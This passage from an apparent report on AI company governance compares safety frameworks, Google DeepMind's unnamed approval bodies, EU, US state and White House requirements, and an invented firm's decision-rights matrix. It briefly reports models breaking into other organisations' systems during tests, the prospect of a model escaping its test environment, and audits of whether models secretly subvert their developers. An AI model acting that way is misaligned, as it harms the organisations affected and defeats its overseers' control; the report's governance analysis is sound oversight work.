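| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% | Nine companies at 10% or below |

No company's text scores well on all four roles: risk officer, advisory committee, internal audit and board committee. OpenAI has the best-described advisory committee but doesn't mention internal audit. Only Anthropic describes a risk officer in detail, but the version the researchers read includes no board committee for risk. Internal audit is the weakest of the four, although in the three lines model it is the function that would discover whether the others work.

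Bodies with the same score can also have different powers. OpenAI's board may reverse executives' decisions, while at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Both score 90% because the criterion concerns whether the framework establishes board-level oversight. OpenAI's advisory group also scores 90%, although the chief executive can decide without it. The researchers scored its power to challenge management separately and gave it 50%, which seems about right.

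Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for their rules on whether a model may go ahead. Google DeepMind is one of the ten, although its framework does not name the body that applies the rules. A framework can evidently score at least 50% without saying who judges whether a model meets its conditions for release.

### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not model cards (the documents that describe a released model), research papers or anything internal. Suppose one company publishes a clause giving a board committee oversight of every release, but the committee never meets. A second company has a committee that meets every week and has twice delayed a model, but it publishes nothing about it. On this criterion, the first would score highly and the second would get 0%.

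The researchers acknowledge this and give an example of poor follow-through. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also note that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company that commits to an outside audit scores well even if it hires an auditor who knows little about AI.

A low score is weak evidence of poor safety work. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders can hold the company to very little, since nobody can show that a company broke a rule it never published. A high score means the company has published something outsiders can check, but someone still has to check it. The researchers defend their approach by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly. That is reasonable for governance, where describing who decides reveals few technical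 secrets.

The ranking depends heavily on this choice. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also placed Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch and the index count research and other evidence of safety work as well as the framework. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to assess what a company does or what it has promised.

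### Google's councils

On governance alone, Google DeepMind scored 12%, tenth of the twelve. It is the Google division that develops the Gemini models, and it does have review bodies. Google describes them in several documents, and no single one covers them all:

| Body | Who sits on it | What Google has published about its role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles; advises teams |
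| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Works with the first council to guard against extreme risks from very powerful AI |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Not given | A Google body that the February 2025 framework names as a possible approver |
| Launch Review forum | Not given | "Approves model releases" |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Gives views and recommendations to the board and management |

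AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The first two rows come from Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety*, and the last two from Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026).

The AGI Futures Council includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it is an advisory body on long-term matters such as the spread of benefits and international standards. The AGI Safety Council works more closely with the models, and the web page doesn't mention any directors on it. Neither document describes a board committee that can stop a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

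The Launch Review forum is the only body with a stated right to decide on model releases. Google does not name its chair or members or say whom it reports to. Applications built on the models go through separate launch reviews, so one group may approve a model and another may approve the product that gives it access to a user's browser.

### From named councils to an "appropriate governance function"

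The framework used to be more specific. In version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, February 2025), a model that came close to a dangerous level of capability triggered a response plan. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the plan, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how Google was applying the framework.

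Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, came out in September and dropped all three names, along with the approval of response plans to which they had been attached. Stelling and colleagues present the change as replacing the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and lowered the company's score for it. However, that phrase applies to the safety case for a model, and version 2.0 had not named the approver of safety cases either.

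The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April. It adds a one-paragraph section on governance, which describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly defined responsibilities, safety reviews and escalation procedures, but names no body, officer or escalation route. A list of changes at the end records this addition but does not explain why the names are missing.

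Version 3.1 uses two similar phrases for what may be different bodies. The "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached a threshold can be released to the public or put to high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework, but the text leaves unclear whether they can reject an update or only comment on it.

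The function's role has grown, although it has no name. Version 3.1 introduced a lower set of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and the function must now also accept the risk of models that reach those. It must also agree before Google skips the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, the kind of limited trial that caused trouble between OpenAI and Microsoft.

There is a gap one step earlier, when Google assesses whether a model has reached any threshold. If the assessment concludes that it has not, the framework treats the model's risk as acceptable and the function has nothing to decide. The framework uses "we" both for whoever reaches that conclusion and for whoever judges that an updated model has changed too little to need a new assessment. The civilian agencies and the Pentagon have the same weakness in their rules, which make it less clear who decides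 that a case is exempt than who decides the cases that are not.

The function may also consider marginal risk, which compares the model's risk with that of rival models. If Anthropic relies heavily on this comparison, the decision goes to its board and the trust. In Google's framework, marginal risk is one factor among several, and relying on it requires no higher approval.

### Who approved a release

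Google's documents can be read in two ways about who approves a release. The Launch Review forum may be the "appropriate governance function", so that one body both accepts the risk and approves the launch. Or a council may accept the risk first, and the forum then decides on the launch. Under the second arrangement either body could stop a model, which is safer as long as neither relies on the other to do its work. Google has not published which arrangement it uses.

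In its account of Gemini 3, Google describes the safety evidence fairly fully but does not identify who weighed it. Google says it published a report on how it tested the model against the framework's thresholds and "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The UK's AI Security Institute had early access, and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research supplied assessments.

An earlier release suggests that names alone would not have helped much. Version 2.0, with its three councils, was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but that there was still no card a week later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)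 reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter.

Those commitments included public reporting of capabilities and risk assessments. In its framework, Google promised only to "aim" to inform governments about certain dangerous models, so the late report did not breach the framework. The councils' approval applied to response plans, and outsiders could not tell whether the model had needed one. Naming the councils would have been more useful if Google had also promised to publish which of them reviewed each model and when.

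### No new ranking in 2026

No one appears to have rescored the twelve frameworks in 2026. The revised text by Stelling and colleagues mentions Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but keeps the scores for the May 2025 version, and it scores version 3.0 of Google's framework, not 3.1. The published order is therefore unchanged, with Anthropic first and OpenAI one point behind, but Anthropic and Google have both replaced the versions that were scored.

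A new assessment could easily reverse the order of the top two. Anthropic has since removed its unilateral commitment to pause, which would probably lower its score, and has given its trust more to approve, which would probably raise it. Its board's safety and risk committee would probably not raise the 25% score for board oversight, because the policy does not mention the committee.

Google's governance score would probably rise only slightly, because merely mentioning escalation procedures scores about 10% on the researchers' scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the update an improvement overall, particularly for the lower thresholds and tighter security, neither of which concerns who makes decisions.

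### Whether to name the committees

Google does not explain why it dropped the names, but there are legitimate reasons for doing so. Large companies reorganise often, and a framework that names a dissolved council misleads readers, as the Pentagon's outdated documents do. A general phrase avoids this problem. Naming the committee that approves a model could also create a security risk, because people would know whom to lobby, deceive or hack. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, so the missing names need not mean weaker review.

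The security argument is weak in Google's case, because Google publishes the names of the people who lead two of the councils. It also named the Launch Review forum in February 2026, two months before it issued a framework without names. An attacker can find this information in an afternoon, but it is missing from the framework, where a reader would expect to find it.

Reorganisation is a better reason, but the framework could easily allow for it by naming a body "or its successor" and linking to a dated list that Google updates when something changes. Google has already revised the framework three times since May 2024 and keeps a list of past versions.

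The strongest argument for names concerns the word "appropriate", which lets a company choose the approver case by case. An invented calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose three councils judge a risky release independently, and each would refuse it half the time:

- If all three must approve, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.
- If the rules fix one council in advance, the chance of a refusal is 50%.
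- If managers may rely on whichever council agrees, they fail only when all three refuse, which happens 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time.

The "and/or" in version 2.0 was compatible with all three rules, and so is "appropriate governance function". Because any council's approval would satisfy the wording, an auditor who has only the published text could not detect managers choosing the council most likely to approve. Nothing suggests that this happens at Google, and the company's internal rules may well specify who must approve.

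Names therefore matter less than a few facts about the approver. Google could state that one body, chosen before the assessment begins, accepts the risk of every model that reaches a threshold. It could also state the chair's rank, whether the chair is responsible for the launch date, and which Alphabet directors are told of a refusal. Google could publish all of this without identifying individual members or revealing how it tests a model.

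## Requirements from outside: the EU code, US state laws and the White House accord

Google can leave its approving body unnamed partly because it writes its own framework. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, laws in several US states, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House now limit what developers may leave out. These outside requirements deal mostly with what a company must write down or have checked, and much less with who may stop a release.

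### The EU code's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task. Providers have extra duties if their models carry *systemic risk*, as in practice the most capable models on the EU market do. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the Code. Its part on systemic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has ten commitments, and the eighth concerns who is responsible for that risk.

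A company that signs this chapter promises to assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
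| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief auditor or similar, with internal audit and, where appropriate, outside assessors |

The drafters treat the standard arrangement as sufficient, but a company may choose another that suits its structure. Smaller companies get lighter versions. The four responsibilities closely follow the three lines model, with the board's responsibility above the other three.

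The strictest detail is that the executive who monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. In October 2024, before the Code existed, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as responsible scaling officer too. Under the standard arrangement he could own the risk, but someone else would have to monitor it. Anthropic has since signed the Code and may well have assigned the monitoring to another executive for EU purposes.

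Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the board must oversee how the company divides these resources. Including computing power makes sense because safety tests use the same chips that product teams want. The last part of the commitment concerns *risk culture*. For example, staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and their incentives should not reward excessive risk-taking.

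METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a chapter on risk responsibility with the same three parts. A company that adapted it would have an obvious place to record who does what, which several published frameworks lack.

In the invented company from the first section, the Code's standard arrangement would give oversight to the board committee, ownership of the risk to the head of product, monitoring to the responsible officer and assurance to internal audit. The Code covers these roles and their reporting lines, but it doesn't settle whether the officer may refuse a release when the head of product accepts the risk. Signatories commit not to go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable, but each company decides who makes that finding.

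The EU code requires something close to a decision record. When a signatory releases a model, it must send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a report explaining how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office also receives the company's framework, which must describe how responsibility is allocated. Google signed the code, so the AI Office should be able to find out which body accepts the risk of a Gemini model. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk.

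### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

The Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of the code. Meta must still obey the Act but has to satisfy the AI Office in another way.

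The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code. The Act's article on systemic risk requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, without specifying who inside the company must do so. A signatory that never appoints a monitoring executive therefore commits no offence by that alone, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance and can probably expect closer questioning.

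Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these providers' models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that breaks the safety rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These decision rights cover withdrawal after release, which several of the organisations in the earlier cases assigned to nobody. But they belong to a regulator, which will normally learn of a danger later than the company's own staff.

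So far the Commission has mainly asked questions, though the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties. Neither account mentions a question about how a company allocates responsibility.

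The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By October it had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some experts think it does not cover these incidents. A Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If those experts are right, the EU rules have the same gap as OpenAI's 2025 framework, which did not name anyone who could refuse a risky test.

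Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has to check when each model went on the market as well as who developed it.

### California's published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework on catastrophic risk that describes the internal governance practices it uses to make sure it follows the framework. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

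SB 53 requires documents, and a company can satisfy both requirements without naming a committee, an officer or anyone with the right to refuse. But the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that does not follow its own framework. A voluntary promise about who reviews a release therefore becomes enforceable once it appears in the framework.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company whose framework says the safety committee reviews every release breaks the law if it skips one review, but hardly any conduct would breach a framework that says "appropriate functions" review releases, which is close to Google's current wording. A company can also keep its more exact rules in a different document. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, and the penalty may apply to that text and not to the Preparedness Framework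 its staff use.

Another clause requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google removed the names of its councils from its framework in September 2025, three months before the law took effect. It would now have to explain such a change if it counted as material.

The law also creates one firm reporting line. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees who believe the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors may do nothing with the information, but the reports make it hard for them to claim they did not know.

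Private plaintiffs have also started to use the law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a California computer crime law and cite SB 53 to argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents is not a sufficient defence.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

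New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. This would have helped outsiders by giving them a particular person to question, though that person might not have had the power to refuse a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Like that law, the Act mainly regulates documents. According to Hochul's announcement, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

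Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can compare the document with practice, for instance by asking for the signature approving each release. This would show whether the people with decision rights on paper used them. But an audit does not give anyone a decision right, and an annual audit may not find a skipped review until months after the model reached customers.

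In autumn 2026 California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The laws address the risk that a company hires an auditor who knows little about AI, but they do not change who makes decisions inside a developer. Illinois will need many AI auditors only if many developers meet its threshold, though even a few large developers would strain a field with few experienced firms.

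### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which fit the three lines model fairly well:

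| Layer | What it should do | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | First line |
| Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems found | Second line, or third if it is independent of management |
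| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls independently | Outside the three lines |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes problems | The board, above the lines |

(*Alignment* here means whether a model does what its developers intend.)

The accord does not clearly provide for internal audit. A company could meet the second layer's requirements with a safety team that answers to the head of research, and nobody inside the company would check that team's work independently. The board committee could solve this by taking responsibility for appointing and dismissing the team's head.

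The second layer also depends on whether the team can stop work. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI overlooked employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Under the accord, a company should give its team the power to get problems fixed. A team with that power might have won the argument, but only if its charter let it delay a test despite the executives' objections.

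The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcement, Duball reports. According to Business Standard, it provides no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company may choose its own. Without a shared standard, favourable opinions from different auditors may not be comparable. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

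The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law "over time". A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord to reporters as a start. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission could in principle bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to be keeping the accord. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the administration's AI task force.

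That task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, one of the ten federal groups that GAO counted. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The task force's other leaders include Emil Michael, the Under Secretary to whom the Pentagon's chief AI officer now reports.

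### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December the task force met the companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum internal standards for those controls.
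- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That claim has some merit, because dates make the promises easier to check. The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it would naturally test against. The committee may also meet on the day the standards are due, before anybody has worked under them.

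The White House also says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". In the three lines model, continuous monitoring is second-line work, and an auditor who does it would later have to judge their own monitoring. The accord's original wording, which has the auditor assess whether the controls work, is better.

The promise about the board committee may be weaker because executives signed the accord, and normally only a board can create a committee of its directors. "The board" is ambiguous at several of these companies. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and OpenAI's existing safety committee belongs to the board of its non-profit foundation. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting. Each company should state which board it means.

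OpenAI has done most in public under the accord's name. Its four outside assessors have quite different jobs, which ITPro describes, and not all of them are audits:

| Assessor | Task | Does it test OpenAI's controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Yes |
| METR | Run separate assessments of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes |
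| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Yes, for one set of tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help find and fix faults | Only in part; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it helps the first line repair a model and isn't an assessment for the board of whether the first line does its job. Apollo's work comes closest to the third layer. According to thezvi, its team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

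The assessors' independence is limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI will choose which staff its team may speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what the company promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

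Much of that criticism concerns a different promise, Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, a lower standard that thezvi thinks OpenAI has plausibly met. However, an auditor normally chooses whom to interview, and a company that makes that choice instead can keep the auditor away from an engineer who objected. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a dispute procedure, which are features of a serious audit.

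Anthropic seems to have most of the third and fourth layers in place, since METR has staff inside the company and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. However, Anthropic arranged for the evaluators under Dario Amodei's own commitment, not under the accord, and METR's role would still need to be defined as an audit of Anthropic's controls.

The other four signatories do not appear to have named an auditor or an independent board committee under the accord by early December. Google had outside organisations such as Apollo Research test its Gemini 3 model, but the accord requires somebody to examine whether the company's controls work. The AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors, only advises. Meta, Nvidia and xAI could each quickly give the task to an existing board committee, but an audit committee that already oversees the accounts may have little time or expertise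 for AI safety, and its charter would need a new clause.

### The three kinds of requirement compared

| | EU Code and AI Act | US state laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must write | A framework that allocates four responsibilities, and a report on each model | A framework that describes internal governance practices | Minimum internal standards for controls |
| Who sees it | The AI Office; the public may see summaries | The public, with some redactions; state agencies receive incident reports | The company and its auditor; the companies will announce their process for controls |
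| Who checks it | The AI Office, which can test models itself | Attorneys general; in Illinois, independent auditors from 2028 | An auditor that the company hires, and its board committee |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model | In California, up to $1 million per violation | None |
| Effect on decision rights | Sets roles and reporting lines; the Commission can stop a model | Binds the company to whatever rights it publishes | Creates an overseeing committee with no stated right to stop a model |

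The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. A single violation in California costs at most $1 million, about 0.005% of turnover if the two currencies are roughly equal. The company would have to skip about 600 reviews before its California penalties could match the maximum EU fine. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies only below €500 million of turnover, where it exceeds 3%. But California can penalise a company directly for ignoring its own rules on who reviews a model, whereas the Commission would have to show that the failure also broke the Act.

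A company subject to all three may describe its oversight three times. Its EU framework might assign oversight to the directors of a European subsidiary, its California framework might refer to "senior leadership", and under the accord it might designate a committee of the parent company's board. Even if each description is accurate, responsibilities could still overlap. The company could avoid this by keeping one dated list of bodies and their decision rights, approved by the parent board, and using it to describe oversight in every outside filing.

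## Writing the record and auditing it: a worked example

Larkfield, an invented AI developer with 700 staff, trains its own models, lets employees use them and sells access to customers. This example shows how a company can write a single list of its review bodies and their decision rights, and how an auditor can test that list.

### Five bodies and eight decisions

Larkfield set up its five review bodies in different years, and different people signed the documents behind them:

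| Body | Members | Founding document |
|---|---|---|
| Training Review Group | Engineers from research and security | Memorandum between the heads of the two departments |
| Safety Committee | Nine staff from research, product, security and legal | Charter signed by the chief executive |
| Safety Officer | One executive | Letter of appointment from the chief executive, and the company's safety policy |
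| Incident Group | Security staff on call | Charter signed by the chief executive |
| Board Risk Committee | Three directors | Board resolution |

The work starts with a list of recurring decisions, of which Larkfield has eight. Staff should draw the list from last year's calendar of training runs, launches and incidents, because the documents cover only the decisions their writers thought of.

Next, someone copies the sentence that grants each power, with its document and date, and turns the verb into a letter for a responsibility matrix. "Approves" or "orders" becomes an A (accountable), "advises" or "reviews" a C (consulted), and "receives reports" an I (informed). "Oversees" could mean any of these, so whoever signed the document has to explain which one it means. The research or product team does the work in every row, so the matrix leaves out the R (responsible).

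Each body then fills in its own column from memory, without seeing the others' answers. Some overlaps exist only in what people believe, so nobody can find them by reading the documents alone. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* similarly has auditors collect and review organisation charts and governance board charters, then interview managers and staff to learn whether people at all levels understand who may do what.

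At Larkfield the result is:

| Decision | Training Review Group | Safety Committee | Safety Officer | Incident Group | Board Risk Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | A | – | I | – | – |
| Run a hazardous test | C | – | A | I | – |
| Let staff use a new model | – | – | – | – | – |
| Release a model | – | C | A | – | I |
| Pause a released model | – | I | A | A | I |
| Accept a remaining risk | – | C | A | – | A |
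| Waive a safety rule | – | C | A | – | I |
| Close an incident | – | – | C | A | I |

Three of the eight rows, or 37.5%, are defective:

- **Pausing a model is an overlap.** The Safety Officer's letter lets her "suspend any model", and the Incident Group's charter lets it "take all measures needed to contain an incident".
- **Accepting a risk is an overlap.** Under the safety policy, the Safety Officer accepts remaining risks for the company. The board reserved "significant" risks for its own committee, and nobody has defined "significant".
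- **Staff use is a gap.** Every document concerns "release", which the safety policy defines as giving customers access.

Even an organisation with a clear chain of charters can leave doubt about who may stop an AI tool. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) sets out how the audit agency governs its own AI. GAO's Executive Committee established a Technology and Data governance board, which chartered an AI Council. The Council recommends uses of AI and the board approves them. GAO writes that the Council and the board will consider suspending or ending tools that miss their targets for cost, schedule or performance. An earlier passage limits the Council to recommending termination, so the board probably decides, but a manager who reads only the page on monitoring could think that either body can decide. GAO rates its governance of AI as "developing", the middle of three levels.

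### Repairing the three rows

For the pause, Larkfield should first ask whether the overlap is useful. Suppose the Safety Officer answers an urgent call within 15 minutes 80% of the time. If she alone can order a pause, one urgent call in five goes unanswered. If the Incident Group is just as easy to reach, and its absences are independent of hers, both are missing only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Two holders are therefore better than one for stopping a model. They are worse for restarting it, because whichever of them is more easily satisfied can bring the model back. The new clause separates the two powers:

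> The Safety Officer and the Incident Group may each order an immediate pause of any released model without anyone else's approval. Only the Safety Officer may end a pause, and she does so in writing after hearing from the Incident Group.

For accepting a risk, both holders need a boundary that they will apply in the same way. Replacing "significant" with a scale of low, moderate and high helps, provided that each level has a definition. It also matters who gives the rating. If the Safety Officer did so, she would decide which risks the directors ever see, so the clause gives the job to others:

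The Safety Committee rates every remaining risk as low, moderate or high before anyone accepts it. The Safety Officer may accept a low or moderate risk, but only the Board Risk Committee may accept a high one. If at least two Safety Committee members give a higher rating than their colleagues, the higher rating applies.

Suppose a new model gives partial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Seven of the nine members rate the risk moderate and two rate it high, which is enough to send the decision to the directors. The directors will have to hold some extra meetings under this rule. If the burden becomes unreasonable, they can raise the threshold from two high ratings to three, but a manager who wants a quick launch cannot.

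The gap takes more thought, because nobody at Larkfield has done this job before. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose two new bodies for it. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff tests a model before employees use it, applies limits on access and writes a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board uses that report, rather than tests of its own, to decide whether staff may use the model. If it approves the model, it also writes the policy on who may use it and for what.

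Stix and colleagues would prefer outside experts on the board, because employees have more conflicts of interest. They suggest that officials from selected government agencies could form the board if models become a matter of national security. They also want the board to be able to check what happens after approval, through usage logs, reviews of access permissions after a near miss and the right to ask for an outside assessment. They call the scheme a first prototype. It draws on rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, but it has no record of use. They concede that an outside board can fail if others have the authority to overrule or disband it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

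A company of 700 people might struggle to staff a separate board. Larkfield can keep the most valuable part, the separation between those who test and those who decide, and give the decision to an existing officer:

> No employee or AI system may use a new model for practical work until the Safety Officer has approved the use in writing. She bases her decision on a report from the testing team, and her approval lists the permitted users and purposes. A model that the company has trained further counts as new. Only the Board Risk Committee may overrule a refusal.

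The mention of AI systems matters because one model may call on another without an employee deciding that it should. The last sentence protects the Safety Officer from the chief executive, who appointed her and may want the new model to speed up research. She is still less independent than an outside board would be.

The three repaired rows become five, since pausing and accepting a risk each split in two. An S marks a body that may stop something on its own authority without being the accountable holder:

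| Decision | Training Review Group | Safety Committee | Safety Officer | Incident Group | Board Risk Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let staff use a new model | – | C | A | – | I |
| Pause a released model | – | I | A | S | I |
| End a pause | – | I | A | C | I |
| Accept a low or moderate risk | – | C | A | – | I |
| Accept a high risk | – | C | C | – | A |

The full matrix now has ten rows, and each has exactly one A.

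### Choosing the instrument for each clause

A good clause in the wrong document will not hold. Larkfield can choose the document by asking four questions about each clause.

The person or body that signs a clause must rank above everyone it binds. The rule on high risks must bind the chief executive, who might otherwise accept such a risk himself, so it belongs in a board resolution. An order from the chief executive is enough to bind the product and security departments when somebody pauses a model. But he can revoke his own order, so the rule on ending a pause should also go into the resolution if the directors want it to stay in force when he is impatient to end one.

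Decision rights should change rarely, while names, deputies and telephone numbers change every few months. Larkfield should put the rights in the resolution or the safety policy, and the names and contact details in an annex that the Safety Officer may update. The annex must not contain any decision rights, because she could then give herself new ones. The opposite problem is putting details that soon change in a formal document. The Pentagon set its chief AI officer's reporting line in a directive and changed it within nine months.

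Larkfield needs the text within three weeks, when its researchers want to start using their next model, but the board doesn't meet for ten weeks. The chief executive can close the gap today by signing an interim order that expires after 90 days, which leaves the directors 20 days to spare after their meeting. The order should also state that if it expires before the board has acted, no new staff use may begin, so that a delay doesn't reopen the gap.

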